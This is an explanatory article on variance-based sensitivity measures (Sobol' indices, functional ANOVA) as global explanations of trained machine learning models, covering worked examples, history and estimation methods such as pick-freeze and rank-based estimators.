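# Variance-based importance measures as explanations of trained machine learning models

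## Background: explaining a trained model by the variance of its output

A variance-based importance measure expresses how much of the variation in a model's output comes from one of its inputs. For example, if a bank's model gives some applicants high risk scores and others low ones, the measures show how much of that spread comes from differences in income and how much from differences in age. Engineers and statisticians developed these measures for computer simulations of physical systems. Analysts now also compute them for machine learning models, because the calculation needs only the model's inputs and outputs and no knowledge of its internal workings.

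### Models that nobody can read

A trained model is a function that takes a list of values, the inputs, and returns an output such as a price, a probability or a class. Machine learning texts often call the inputs features, while statisticians call them covariates or predictors. A training algorithm chooses the function by adjusting the model until its outputs fit a set of recorded examples. After training, the function stays fixed, and anyone with access to it can evaluate it at any input values.

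Computing a trained model's output is much easier than following how the model reaches it. A decision tree asks a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, and is readable if it is small. A random forest averages the outputs of several hundred such trees, and *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance* gives this averaging as the reason forests are not interpretable in themselves. Retracing one prediction through 500 trees, each ten questions deep, would require checking 5,000 comparisons and would explain only that prediction. Neural networks are even harder to follow because they pass the inputs through layers of weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear function after each, so one input typically affects many later quantities and a single weight has little meaning alone.

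Such a model is usually called a black box. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Position Paper*, apply the term even when the internal workings are accessible, if they are too complex for a human to understand. A network can therefore be a black box even if a company publishes all its weights.

A transparent model is simple enough in form for a person to read how the inputs produce the output. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of seven if-then statements that estimate a patient's risk of a stroke within a year. The statements were learned from the records of 12,586 patients with an irregular heartbeat.

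### Kinds of explanation

A post-hoc explanation describes a trained model without changing it, so it does not affect the model's accuracy. But the explanation can mislead even when the model predicts well. Murdoch and colleagues define descriptive accuracy as the degree to which an interpretation method captures the relationships the model has learned.

Some post-hoc methods are also model-agnostic, meaning they work on any type of model because they use only its inputs and outputs. Others depend on how the model is built. Saliency maps, for example, colour an image by how strongly the output responds to each pixel, and computing them usually relies on gradients taken through the layers of a neural network.

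Explanations can also be local or global. A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as why this applicant received this score, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over a whole population of cases. Sensitivity analysis, the older field that studies how a model's output depends on its inputs, uses the two words slightly differently. In that field, a local method typically takes the derivative of the output at one chosen point, and a global method lets all the inputs vary over their ranges. *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol', 2001) accordingly treats global indices as a tool for studying the model itself rather than one particular solution.

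In their basic form, variance-based measures are post-hoc, model-agnostic and global. They describe the model's output, and they describe the world only to the extent that the model is accurate. Scholbeck and colleagues point out that nobody can determine from the predictive model alone whether an input causes a change in the real outcome. That requires further assumptions, such as a causal diagram.

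### How much of the variance one input explains

The variance of a quantity is the average squared distance from its mean. It is zero if the quantity never changes, and it grows as the values spread out. Defining the variance of a model's output requires an input distribution, which specifies the cases to average over and how often each occurs.

Suppose a model predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital from two inputs, age group and type of admission. The four combinations of these inputs are equally common in this invented example.

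| Predicted stay in days | Planned admission | Emergency admission | Average over admission types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 65 or over | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Average over age groups | 3 | 9 | 6 |

The overall mean is 6 days. The four predictions lie 4, 0, 2 and 6 days away from it, so the variance is (16 + 0 + 4 + 36) / 4 = 14.

Now suppose that someone knows only the type of admission. The average prediction is 3 days for planned admissions and 9 for emergencies. These averages are the conditional expectation of the output given the admission type, which is the mean output among cases that share a value of that input. Their mean is 6 and their variance is 9. Some variation remains within each type because age also affects the prediction. The variance is 1 among planned admissions and 9 among emergencies, which averages to 5. The variance of the averages (9) and the average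 variance within types (5) add up to the original 14.

They always add up. The law of total variance states that, for an output Y and an input X,

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X)\big].$$

The first term on the right is the variance of the group averages, and the second is the average of the variances within the groups. The law follows from writing each prediction's deviation from the overall mean as the sum of its deviation from its group's average and that average's deviation from the overall mean. Squaring this sum and averaging over all predictions gives the two terms plus a cross term, which is zero because deviations from a group's average cancel out within the group.

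The share of variance that an input explains is the first term divided by the total. For the admission type it is 9/14, or 64%. For age, the row averages of 4 and 8 have a variance of 4, so the share is 4/14, or 29%. The share also measures how much knowing that one input improves a guess of the model's output, because the conditional expectation is the guess with the lowest average squared error that the input allows. With no inputs known, the best guess is always 6, and the error is 14. Knowing the admission type changes the best guess to 3 or 9 and lowers the error to 5, a reduction of 64%.

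The two shares add up to 93%. The remaining 7% comes from the interaction between the two inputs, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. Being 65 or over adds two days to a planned stay but six to an emergency one.

Learning the value of an input can leave the output more uncertain. Among patients aged 65 or over, the predictions are 4 and 12, which gives a variance of 16, compared with 14 for all patients. Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues (2008) warn of this in their textbook *Global Sensitivity Analysis* and average the variance over all the values that the input can have. This average never exceeds the total variance.

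Inputs such as income take too many values for a table, so Saltelli and colleagues use a scatterplot, with the input on the horizontal axis and the model's output on the vertical axis. They divide the points into thin vertical slices and take the mean output in each. The more these means vary from slice to slice, the more of the output's variance the input explains by itself.

These shares depend on the distribution of the inputs as well as on the model. If only one patient in fifty in each age group were an emergency, the model's four predictions would be the same, but admission type would have a share of 38% and age a share of 58%, reversing their order.

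### Ranking inputs and screening them out

People who compute importance measures mostly want to know which inputs matter most (ranking) or which inputs they can ignore (screening). The share of the output's variance that an input explains by itself cannot be used for both purposes.

If the predictions in the table were instead 2 and 6 days for younger patients and 6 and 2 for older ones, every row and every column would average 4. Neither age nor admission type alone would explain any of the variance, but together they would determine the output completely. Anyone who dropped both inputs because their individual shares were zero would lose all the variation in the output. Sobol' described a similar case in chemistry, in which the amounts of two elements each have a small effect but the compounds that contain both have a large one.

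Screening instead needs the variance that remains, on average, when all the other inputs are known. In the original table, this is 5 out of 14 for age, because only age still varies within a column. If the inputs are independent and this variance is zero for one of them, that input has no influence anywhere in its range, alone or in combination with others, and an analyst can fix it at any value.

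Saltelli and colleagues insist that analysts choose between such questions before computing anything. There are many statistics of importance, and each generally ranks the inputs differently, so a table of many such statistics does not show the reader which input is important. *Variance-based importance measures for machine learning model interpretability* applies the same advice to trained models, where the right measure depends on whether the user wants to detect influential inputs or rank them, and also on the data and the kind of model.

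An example from the textbook shows both questions at work on a small simulator. The model concerns an infection in a village of 1,000 people, and its output is the early growth rate of the infection, equal to

1,000 × infection coefficient × contact coefficient − recovery rate − death rate.

Saltelli and colleagues gave each of the four inputs a range of plausible values and ran the model 7,680 times. The infection coefficient alone explained about 49% of the variance and the contact coefficient about 41%, with the interaction between the two accounting for most of the rest. The recovery and death rates came out at zero on both the ranking and the screening quantity, so an analyst could hold them constant. This is because both rates lie between 0 and 1, while the product in front of them in the formula often reaches the order of a hundred. The zero for recovery means that it hardly changes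 this output over the assumed ranges, which doesn't tell us whether recovery matters to the villagers.

"Explained" means something slightly different for trained models than for simulators. In engineering, an input is often a physical constant whose exact value is unknown, and engineers rank the inputs to decide which constant to measure first if they want a more certain result. A loan applicant's income, by contrast, varies because applicants differ, so its share of the variance measures how much of the variation in their scores is associated with differences in income.

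### History

The mathematics predates its use in explaining trained models. Hoeffding (1948), in *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, studied the variance and large-sample behaviour of averages of a function over all selections of a few observations from a sample. The variance is easy to calculate once the function is split into a constant, parts that depend on one observation each, and parts that depend on several. Mathematicians still call this the Hoeffding decomposition, a name that the *Hoeffding decomposition* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics traces to the 1948 paper.

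According to Saltelli and colleagues, chemists were the first to use variances for sensitivity analysis, in the early 1970s. Robert Cukier and colleagues developed a method based on Fourier analysis and already knew they would have to handle interactions, but the method was hard to program and few people adopted it. In 1986, Stephen Hora and Ronald Iman proposed measuring an input's importance by the reduction in output variance expected from fixing that input.

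The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' gave the subject its present form. In *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (1990), he proved a theorem on splitting a function into parts of different dimensions and proposed a Monte Carlo (random sampling) algorithm for estimating the sensitivity to any group of inputs. An English version followed in 1993. In 2001, Sobol' called the definition of the indices "more or less evident" and named the algorithm as the main breakthrough, because it estimates them using only values of the function. This later made the indices usable on black boxes. In 1996, Toshimitsu Homma and Andrea Saltelli added the total index, the screening quantity described above, and a computationally practical way to calculate it.

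Early applications were small, such as the models with four or eight variables in *Sensitivity analysis for nonlinear mathematical models* (Saltelli and Sobol', 1995). The methods have since spread to environmental modelling, nuclear safety, energy management and finance, and Scholbeck and colleagues note that the European Union requires sensitivity analysis in policy assessment. The problems have also grown. *Importance measures with dependent inputs* (Clouvel, Iooss and Chabridon, 2025) analyses a neutron-flux calculation at the French electricity company EDF with about 2,000 inputs, many of them correlated.

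Machine learning researchers developed the same ideas largely independently. Scholbeck and colleagues argue that interpreting trained models is a form of sensitivity analysis, and that machine learning researchers redeveloped several of its tools without crediting the originals. Hoeffding's decomposition is better known in machine learning as the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), and many who use it are unaware of its history in sensitivity analysis. Partial dependence, a popular curve of the average prediction against one input, is a redevelopment of an approach already contained in the decomposition.

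The charge of duplication fits some cases better than others. Both fields adopted Shapley values, a 1953 rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, but each could borrow the rule directly from game theory. Machine learning researchers also used the functional ANOVA to find out which training settings affect a model's error, and Scholbeck and colleagues acknowledge that this method was derived from the sensitivity analysis literature.

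Sensitivity analysis and machine learning explanation are becoming less separate. In *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Model Outputs and Importance Measures*, Iooss, Da Veiga and colleagues (2025) list machine learning interpretability among the purposes of their sensitivity analysis software package. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) surveys variance shares together with the explanation methods of machine learning.

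Engineers can often run a simulator at any combination of inputs and trust the result. But a trained model has usually learned from data in which the inputs depend on one another, so some combinations hardly ever occur, and the model's outputs for those combinations may not reflect anything real. Dependence also means that the function may split into parts in more than one way, and that the variances of those parts no longer simply add up to the total variance.

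## Splitting the variance among independent inputs

The split is simplest when the inputs are independent, meaning the values of some inputs carry no information about the values of the others. In the hospital example, age group and admission type are independent because all four combinations are equally common. The functional ANOVA expresses a model's output as the sum of a constant, one piece for each input, and one piece for each combination of two or more inputs. When the inputs are independent, the variances of these pieces add up to the variance of the output.

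### Building the pieces

The construction starts from the overall mean, which is 6 days in the hospital example. It then adds the one-input effects, which statisticians call main effects. Planned admissions average 3 days less than the overall mean and emergencies 3 days more, so the effect of admission type is −3 or +3. The effect of age is −2 for younger patients and +2 for older ones. For an older emergency patient, the mean and the two effects add up to 6 + 3 + 2 = 11 days. The model predicts 12, and the missing day is the interaction. The interaction is +1 for older emergency patients and younger planned ones, and −1 for the other two groups.

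The admission effect has a variance of 9, the age effect 4 and the interaction 1, which add up to the 14 calculated earlier. This kind of arithmetic comes from farming trials. *Sobol’ Indices* (Owen, 2016) introduces it with hypothetical yields for three fertilisers and four potato varieties, modelled on a 1923 paper by Fisher and MacKenzie.

The same steps work for any number of inputs, and for inputs that vary continuously. For an output $Y = f(X_1, \dots, X_d)$, the first pieces are

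$$f_0 = \mathbb{E}[Y], \qquad f_i(X_i) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i] - f_0,$$

$$f_{ij}(X_i, X_j) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i, X_j] - f_0 - f_i(X_i) - f_j(X_j).$$

A three-input interaction is the average output given those three inputs, minus all the smaller pieces that involve only some of them. Larger interactions follow the same rule. The last piece involves every input, and the average output given every input is just the output itself, so the last piece is whatever the others have left over. This is why the pieces always add up exactly to the model:

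$$Y = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(X_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(X_i, X_j) + \dots + f_{12\dots d}(X_1, \dots, X_d).$$

Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, give an equivalent formula that computes each piece directly from conditional averages. For a group of inputs S,

$$f_S(X_S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_T],$$

where $|S|$ is the number of inputs in S, and T runs over all the groups inside S, including the empty group and S itself. For two inputs, this means taking the average given both, subtracting the average given each one, and adding back the overall mean, which the two subtractions have removed twice.

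### Why the variances add up

The variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances if no two terms are correlated. The pieces are uncorrelated because each averages to zero over any one of its own inputs, whatever values the other inputs have. In the hospital table, for example, the interactions of +1 and −1 cancel within every row and every column.

For any two independent inputs, the interaction $f_{12}$ averages to zero over $X_1$ when $X_2$ is fixed. Its first term, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_1, X_2]$, averages to $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_2]$, which equals $f_0 + f_2$. Subtracting $f_0$, $f_2$ and the average of $f_1$, which is zero, leaves zero. Repeating the argument for larger and larger groups of inputs covers all the interactions.

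Now take any two different pieces. At least one input, say $X_1$, appears in one piece and not in the other. If all the other inputs stay fixed while $X_1$ varies, the piece without $X_1$ is a constant and the piece with $X_1$ averages to zero. The product of the two therefore averages to zero as well. Since this is true for every choice of the fixed values, the two pieces are uncorrelated, and

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \sum_i V_i + \sum_{i<j} V_{ij} + \dots + V_{12\dots d},$$

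where each V is the variance of the piece with the same subscript.

Independence matters because the average over $X_1$ has to use the same distribution whatever the values of the other inputs. When the inputs are correlated, that distribution changes with those values, and pieces built this way can be correlated with one another.

### First-order, interaction, closed and total indices

Sobol' indices are variances of pieces, or sums of such variances, divided by the variance of the output. The first-order index uses the piece for one input:

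$$S_i = \frac{V_i}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}.$$

It is the share of the variance explained by knowing that input alone, which was 64% for admission type and 29% for age.

An interaction index, such as $S_{ij} = V_{ij}/\operatorname{Var}(Y)$, is the share of the output variance due to the joint effect of several inputs, beyond the effects of each input alone and of any smaller group of them. For age and admission type, it is 1/14, or about 7%.

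The closed index describes a whole group of inputs, u. It is the share of variance explained by knowing all of them:

$$S^{\mathrm{cl}}_u = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_u]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)} = \frac{1}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)} \sum_{v \subseteq u} V_v.$$

The sum covers every piece whose inputs all belong to the group. In a model of house prices, the closed index of latitude and longitude would measure how much of the variation in predicted prices is explained by location. A pair's closed index differs from its interaction index because it also contains the two first-order indices: $S^{\mathrm{cl}}_{ij} = S_i + S_j + S_{ij}$. Sobol' obtains the interaction index by subtracting the first-order indices from the closed index.

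The total index, which is the quantity used for screening, is the share of variance that remains, on average, when someone knows every input except one:

$$T_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X_{-i})\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)} = 1 - S^{\mathrm{cl}}_{-i} = \frac{1}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)} \sum_{u \ni i} V_u.$$

Here $X_{-i}$ stands for all the inputs except $X_i$. Knowing them accounts for every piece of the variance that does not involve $X_i$, so the remaining variance is the sum of the pieces that do. The total index is 10/14 for admission type and 5/14 for age, and both include the interaction between the two inputs.

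Owen explains the difference between a group's closed and total indices in terms of control. The closed index is the share of the variance that a person controls by controlling the group's inputs. If an adversary controls those inputs, the total index measures the most damage they can do, because it also counts interactions with inputs outside the group.

A model with d inputs has $2^d - 1$ pieces besides the constant, which is 7 for three inputs and 1,048,575 for twenty. Iooss and Lemaître (2014), in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, advise against estimating interactions of more than two inputs, partly because they take long to compute and partly because they are hard to interpret. When there are many inputs, analysts usually compute only the first-order and total indices, or 40 numbers for twenty inputs.

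### A worked example

Consider the model

$$Y = 2X_1 + X_2 + X_2 X_3,$$

where the three inputs are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1.

The mean of the output is 0. Given only $X_1$, the best guess of the output is $2X_1$, because the other terms average to zero. Given only $X_2$, the best guess is $X_2$, because $X_3$ averages to zero, which makes the product average to zero too. Given only $X_3$, the best guess is still 0, because $X_2$ averages to zero. The one-input effects are therefore $2X_1$, $X_2$ and 0.

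Given both $X_2$ and $X_3$, the average output is $X_2 + X_2X_3$. Subtracting the effect of $X_2$ leaves an interaction of $X_2X_3$. These pieces already add up to the whole model, and all other interactions are zero.

The piece $2X_1$ has a variance of 4 and $X_2$ has a variance of 1. The variance of $X_2X_3$ is the average of $X_2^2$ times the average of $X_3^2$, which is also 1. The output's variance is therefore 6, and the indices are as follows.

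| Input | First-order index | Total index | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 4/6 = 0.667 | 4/6 = 0.667 | 0 |
| $X_2$ | 1/6 = 0.167 | 2/6 = 0.333 | 0.167 |
| $X_3$ | 0 | 1/6 = 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Sum | 0.833 | 1.167 | 0.333 |

The closed index of $X_2$ and $X_3$ together is 2/6, half of which is their interaction.

$X_2$ and $X_2X_3$ count as separate shares, even though both contain $X_2$, because they are uncorrelated. $X_3$ is positive as often as negative, so the product has the same sign as $X_2$ half the time and the opposite sign the other half. The two terms are still dependent, since both are small whenever $X_2$ is close to zero, but their variances add up as long as they are uncorrelated.

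### Zero first-order index, zero total index

The first-order index of $X_3$ is zero even though the model uses $X_3$. Raising $X_3$ by one unit raises the output by 2 when $X_2$ is 2 and lowers it by 2 when $X_2$ is −2. These effects cancel in the average over $X_2$, so knowing $X_3$ alone does not help predict the output. It does help once $X_1$ and $X_2$ are known, because all the remaining variance comes from $X_3$.

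The cancellation also depends on $X_2$ having a mean of zero. If its mean were 1, the average output given $X_3$ would be $1 + X_3$, the output's variance would be 7, and the first-order index of $X_3$ would rise from 0 to 1/7, or about 0.143.

A total index of zero cannot result from such cancellation. Its numerator is an average of variances, none of which can be negative, so it is zero only if they all are. The output then stays the same as the input varies, whatever values the other inputs have, except possibly at combinations with probability zero. *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks* (Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo, 2022) states that, with independent inputs, the total index is zero if and only if the output does not depend on the input.

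A total index of zero means only that an input has no effect on the output over the input distribution. A credit model might contain a special rule for applicants over 100 years old and otherwise ignore age. If the distribution includes no such applicants, the total index of age is zero, but the rule is still in the model.

An input's total index is often small but not zero, and an analyst may still want to fix that input at one value. Sobol' measured the resulting error as the average squared difference between the original and simplified models, divided by the output's variance. He proved that this error is never smaller than the fixed input's total index. If the analyst picks the fixed value at random from the input's distribution, the error is less than three times the total index with a probability of at least one half.

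In the example, fixing $X_3$ at a value c gives an error of $(1 + c^2)/6$. At c = 0 the error is 0.167, which equals the total index of $X_3$. At c = 2 it is 0.833, so a poor choice of c can make the approximation inaccurate even though the total index is modest. For a randomly chosen c, the error has about an 84% chance of staying below three times the total index, well above Sobol's guarantee.

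### What the sums reveal about interactions

The first-order indices sum to at most one because they leave out all the interactions, whose variances cannot be negative. The total indices sum to at least one because they count each interaction several times, once for every input that takes part in it. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, write the two sums as

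$$\sum_i S_i = 1 - \frac{1}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}\sum_{|u| \ge 2} V_u \le 1, \qquad \sum_i T_i = \frac{1}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}\sum_{u} |u|\, V_u \ge 1.$$

Both sums equal one only if the model is additive, meaning that it is a sum of functions of one input each. For any other model, neither set of indices adds up to 100% of the variance, so dividing all of it among the inputs requires a further rule for sharing out the interactions, such as Shapley effects.

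The sum of the first-order indices falls below one by the share of variance due to interactions, which is 1/6 in the example. The sum of the total indices exceeds one by the same 1/6, so the model has only two-input interactions. A three-input interaction would lower the first-order sum by its share of the variance but raise the total sum by twice that share.

For a single input, the difference $T_i - S_i$ is the share of variance from all the interactions it takes part in. This difference is zero for $X_1$, so $X_1$ does not interact with other inputs. It is 0.167 for both $X_2$ and $X_3$, and because they are the only inputs with a nonzero difference, they must interact with each other. If four inputs had nonzero differences, the first-order and total indices would not usually show which ones interact, and an analyst would need the pairwise interaction indices.

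Sobol' reports first-order and interaction indices for a test function that multiplies eight factors, each depending on one input. Two inputs have a first-order index of 0.329 each, and the other six have 0.021 each. These eight indices sum to 0.784, which leaves 0.216 of the variance for interactions. The interaction between the two important inputs accounts for 0.110, about half of that remainder, and no other pair exceeds 0.007.

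The amount of interaction also depends on which output the analyst studies. Owen gives indices for a simple flood model with eight inputs, including the river's flow and the height of a dyke. When the output is the height of the water relative to the top of the dyke, the total indices sum to about 1.00, because this height is close to a sum of separate effects of the inputs. When the output is the cost in euros, they sum to about 1.18. The cost includes a fixed amount for damage only if the river overflows, so the effect of a higher flow depends on the height of the dyke.

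The sum of the total indices is called the mean dimension. It is the average number of inputs in a piece, weighted by each piece's share of the variance. In the worked example, 5/6 of the variance belongs to one-input pieces and 1/6 to a two-input piece, so the mean dimension is 7/6. An additive model has a mean dimension of 1, and a model consisting only of an interaction among all d inputs has a mean dimension of d.

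Hahn and colleagues tested whether a neural network picks up the right amount of interaction from data. They used the Ishigami function,

$$7\sin^2(X_2) + \big(1 + 0.1\,X_3^4\big)\sin(X_1),$$

with independent inputs spread evenly between −π and π. As in the worked example, $X_3$ has a first-order index of zero, because it acts only through a product with $\sin(X_1)$, which averages to zero. The function's mean dimension is 1.24. The only interaction is between $X_1$ and $X_3$, so the total index of $X_3$ is 0.24. After training a network on 48,000 examples, Hahn and colleagues estimated the network's mean dimension at 1.241.

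Much larger networks can also have low mean dimensions. Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, studied a network that recognises handwritten digits from 784 pixels. The network computes a score for each of the ten digits before converting the scores to probabilities, and the mean dimensions of these scores ranged from 1.35 to 2.0. Hoyt and Owen conclude that the network mostly uses the pixels one, two or three at a time. With a mean dimension of 2.0, interactions among 100 or more pixels can account for at most 1/99 of the variance, because their share of the variance adds at least 99 times that share to the mean dimension's excess over one. However, Hoyt and Owen drew the pixels independently, so the result describes the network's response to artificial images that lack the correlations between pixels found in real handwriting.

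If interactions among many inputs contribute little, an analyst can describe a model well by keeping only the pieces that involve few inputs. Sobol' credits this idea to the chemist Herschel Rabitz and shows that the error from dropping the other pieces equals the sum of their indices. Leaving out $X_2X_3$ in the worked example therefore gives an error of 1/6 of the variance.

Ferrere and colleagues tried this on neural networks and tree ensembles trained on six real datasets, using a version of the functional ANOVA that allows dependent inputs. Pieces with at most two inputs reproduced 85% to 99% of the variance in the models' predictions. For a superconductivity dataset with 81 inputs, one-input pieces alone reproduced 89% of the variance for the neural network and 86% for the tree ensemble. Larger interactions may not account for all of the remaining variance, because Ferrere and colleagues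 approximated each piece with a limited number of polynomials and had to estimate the input distribution from the data.

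## Estimating the indices from model queries or stored data

The indices in the worked example can be calculated directly from its formula. A trained model is too complicated for that, so an analyst has to estimate its indices from a finite number of outputs. Which method to use depends mainly on whether the analyst can query the model at any inputs or has only a table of stored inputs and outputs.

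### Pick-freeze sampling

When the analyst can query the model, the standard method is pick-freeze. It compares the model's outputs on pairs of input rows that share the values of some inputs (frozen) and have fresh random values for the rest (picked).

The analyst draws two tables, A and B, from the input distribution. Each has N rows and one column per input. For each input $X_i$, the analyst then builds a hybrid table $A_B^{(i)}$ by replacing column i of A with column i of B. For the worked example, $Y = 2X_1 + X_2 + X_2X_3$, one row of each table might look like this.

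| Table | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| B | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| A with $X_1$ from B | −1 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| A with $X_2$ from B | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 2 |
| A with $X_3$ from B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

Replacing $X_3$ alone moves the output from 2 to 6, and half the squared difference is 8. The average of this quantity over many rows approaches 1, the variance that remains when $X_1$ and $X_2$ are known. Dividing by the output's variance of 6 gives the total index of $X_3$, 0.167.

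This works because two independent draws from the same distribution have an average squared difference of twice its variance. Rows of A and $A_B^{(i)}$ share every input except $X_i$, so half their average squared difference is the numerator of the total index. Rows of B and $A_B^{(i)}$ share only $X_i$, so half their average squared difference is the variance left after learning $X_i$ alone. Mohammadi, Challenor and Prieur (2022), in *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R*, credit the resulting estimators to Jansen:

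$$\hat T_i = \frac{\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{v=1}^{N}\big[f(A)_v - f(A_B^{(i)})_v\big]^2}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}, \qquad \hat S_i = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{v=1}^{N}\big[f(B)_v - f(A_B^{(i)})_v\big]^2}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)},$$

where $f(A)_v$ is the output for row v of A, and the analyst estimates Var(Y) from the same outputs.

A first-order estimator named after Saltelli averages the products $f(B)_v\,[f(A_B^{(i)})_v - f(A)_v]$, rather than squares, and divides by the variance. B shares its $X_i$ values with the hybrid table but shares no values with A, so the average approaches the variance of the effect of $X_i$. The R package *sensobol* (2021) combines Saltelli's first-order estimator with Jansen's total estimator by default.

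Jansen's total estimator is useful for screening. If the model ignores an input, replacing that input never changes the output, so the estimate is exactly zero however small N is. First-order estimates lack this guarantee and can even be negative.

The hybrid tables mix values from different rows, so pick-freeze assumes independent inputs.

### What the queries cost

Pick-freeze needs N queries for A, N for B and N for each hybrid table, or N(d + 2) in total for d inputs. With three inputs and N = 1,000, estimating all the first-order and total indices takes 5,000 queries. The 7,680 runs of the infection model described earlier fit this formula, with four inputs and N = 1,280.

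A slow simulator can take too long to run this many times. If each run takes an hour, 5,000 runs take 208 days on one computer. Mohammadi and colleagues note that engineers commonly replace such a simulator with a surrogate model, a fast approximation fitted to a limited number of runs. A trained model that takes a millisecond per prediction can answer 5,000 queries in five seconds. The digit-recognising network with 784 pixels would need 786,000 queries at N = 1,000, which would take about 13 minutes at that speed. The number of queries becomes a concern again if a model takes seconds to run or its owner charges for each query.

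Analysts can also estimate the indices more accurately with the same number of queries by spreading the rows more evenly across the input space. Purely random rows form clusters and leave gaps, so Mohammadi and colleagues use a quasi-random sequence instead.

### Bias in nested simulation

A more direct approach is to follow the definition of the first-order index. The analyst fixes an input at one value, averages the output over m random draws of the other inputs, repeats this for many values, and takes the variance of the averages. This is nested simulation. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation*, show that it overestimates the index, because an average of m outputs still contains some random variation from the other inputs. The excess in the numerator is

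$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y) - V_i}{m}.$$

In the worked example with m = 10, the expected first-order index is therefore about 0.10 instead of 0 for $X_3$ and 0.70 instead of 0.667 for $X_1$, and the bias is largest for the inputs that have the smallest first-order indices.

Raising m reduces the bias but leaves fewer queries for different values of the input. With the best choice of m, using 1,000 times as many queries reduces the average squared error about 100-fold, while pick-freeze reduces it about 1,000-fold. Zhang and Chen point out that classical pick-freeze is a nested simulation with m fixed at two. It avoids the large bias because it multiplies the two outputs instead of squaring their average.

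A correction can also remove the bias. A 2011 estimator measures the variation within each set of m outputs and subtracts its contribution. Zhang and Chen add two estimators based on the jackknife, which recomputes the estimate with part of each set left out and uses the change to cancel the bias. Their plain jackknife is unbiased but converges no faster than ordinary nested simulation, because it estimates the overall mean from the same outputs as the rest of the estimate. Estimating the mean from a separate batch of queries restores the faster rate.

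These results assume random sampling. Many analysts use Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's range into equally probable slices and draws one value from each. Under this scheme, the 2011 correction and the jackknife with a separate mean stay biased even with more queries, unless m also grows. Uncorrected nested simulation, which was among the worst methods under random sampling, was the most reliable under Latin hypercube sampling across large and small first-order indices.

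Under random sampling, the best estimator depends on the size of the index. In tests on two standard functions and a model of rainfall and river flow, Zhang and Chen found classical pick-freeze most accurate for indices above 0.4. It was inaccurate for small indices, where it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. A variant by Owen, which uses four outputs per row, was best below 0.1. Zhang and Chen recommend the jackknife with a separate mean to analysts who do not know the size of the index in advance.

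### Binning and ranking stored data

Sometimes the analyst cannot query the model at all. A lender might release a log of applications and scores but keep the model private.

The simplest estimator for such a table is binning, which takes the scatterplot slices described earlier and divides the variance of their average outputs by the variance of all the outputs. Binning has the same bias as nested simulation. With 1,000 rows in 50 bins, each average covers 20 outputs, so an input with no effect gets a share of about 1/20, or 5%. Ten bins would reduce this to about 1%, but wide bins smooth out real changes in the output and so underestimate the shares of inputs that matter.

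Gamboa, Gremaud and colleagues (2022), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis: a novel generation of mighty estimators based on rank statistics*, do without bins. They sort the table by the input $X_i$ and multiply each output by the next one in the list, pairing the last with the first. Neighbours in the list have almost the same value of $X_i$, while their other inputs are unrelated, so each pair resembles a pick-freeze pair. If $Y_{(1)}, \dots, Y_{(n)}$ are the outputs in sorted order, with $Y_{(n+1)} = Y_{(1)}$ and mean $\bar Y$, the estimate is

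$$\hat S_i = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} Y_{(j)}Y_{(j+1)} - \bar Y^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} Y_{(j)}^2 - \bar Y^2}.$$

Sorting the same table by each input in turn gives all the first-order indices, whereas pick-freeze has to divide its queries among the tables. Gamboa and colleagues give the example of 99 inputs and a budget of 1,000 runs, which leaves pick-freeze only 10 rows per table, even without estimating the total indices.

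They also compared the two methods on a test function with six inputs, giving each method 700 queries and repeating the experiment 500 times. The average squared error of the rank estimates was about a ninth of the pick-freeze error for the most important input, and about a sixth for the others. Ranking can therefore be the better choice for first-order indices even when the analyst can query the model.

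Gamboa and colleagues proved that the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ if the output is a smooth function of the input, with two bounded derivatives. Random forests do not meet this condition, because their outputs change in jumps.

### Why total indices are harder to get from a table

For a group of inputs, an analyst can look for rows that are close together on all of them, since the group has no single sorted order. In *Conditional Mean Independence, Global Sensitivity Analysis, and Variable Screening*, Chatterjee, Niu and Bhattacharya (2026) multiply each row's output by the outputs of its nearest neighbours on those inputs. Averaging these products, subtracting the squared mean of the outputs and dividing by their variance estimates the group's closed index.

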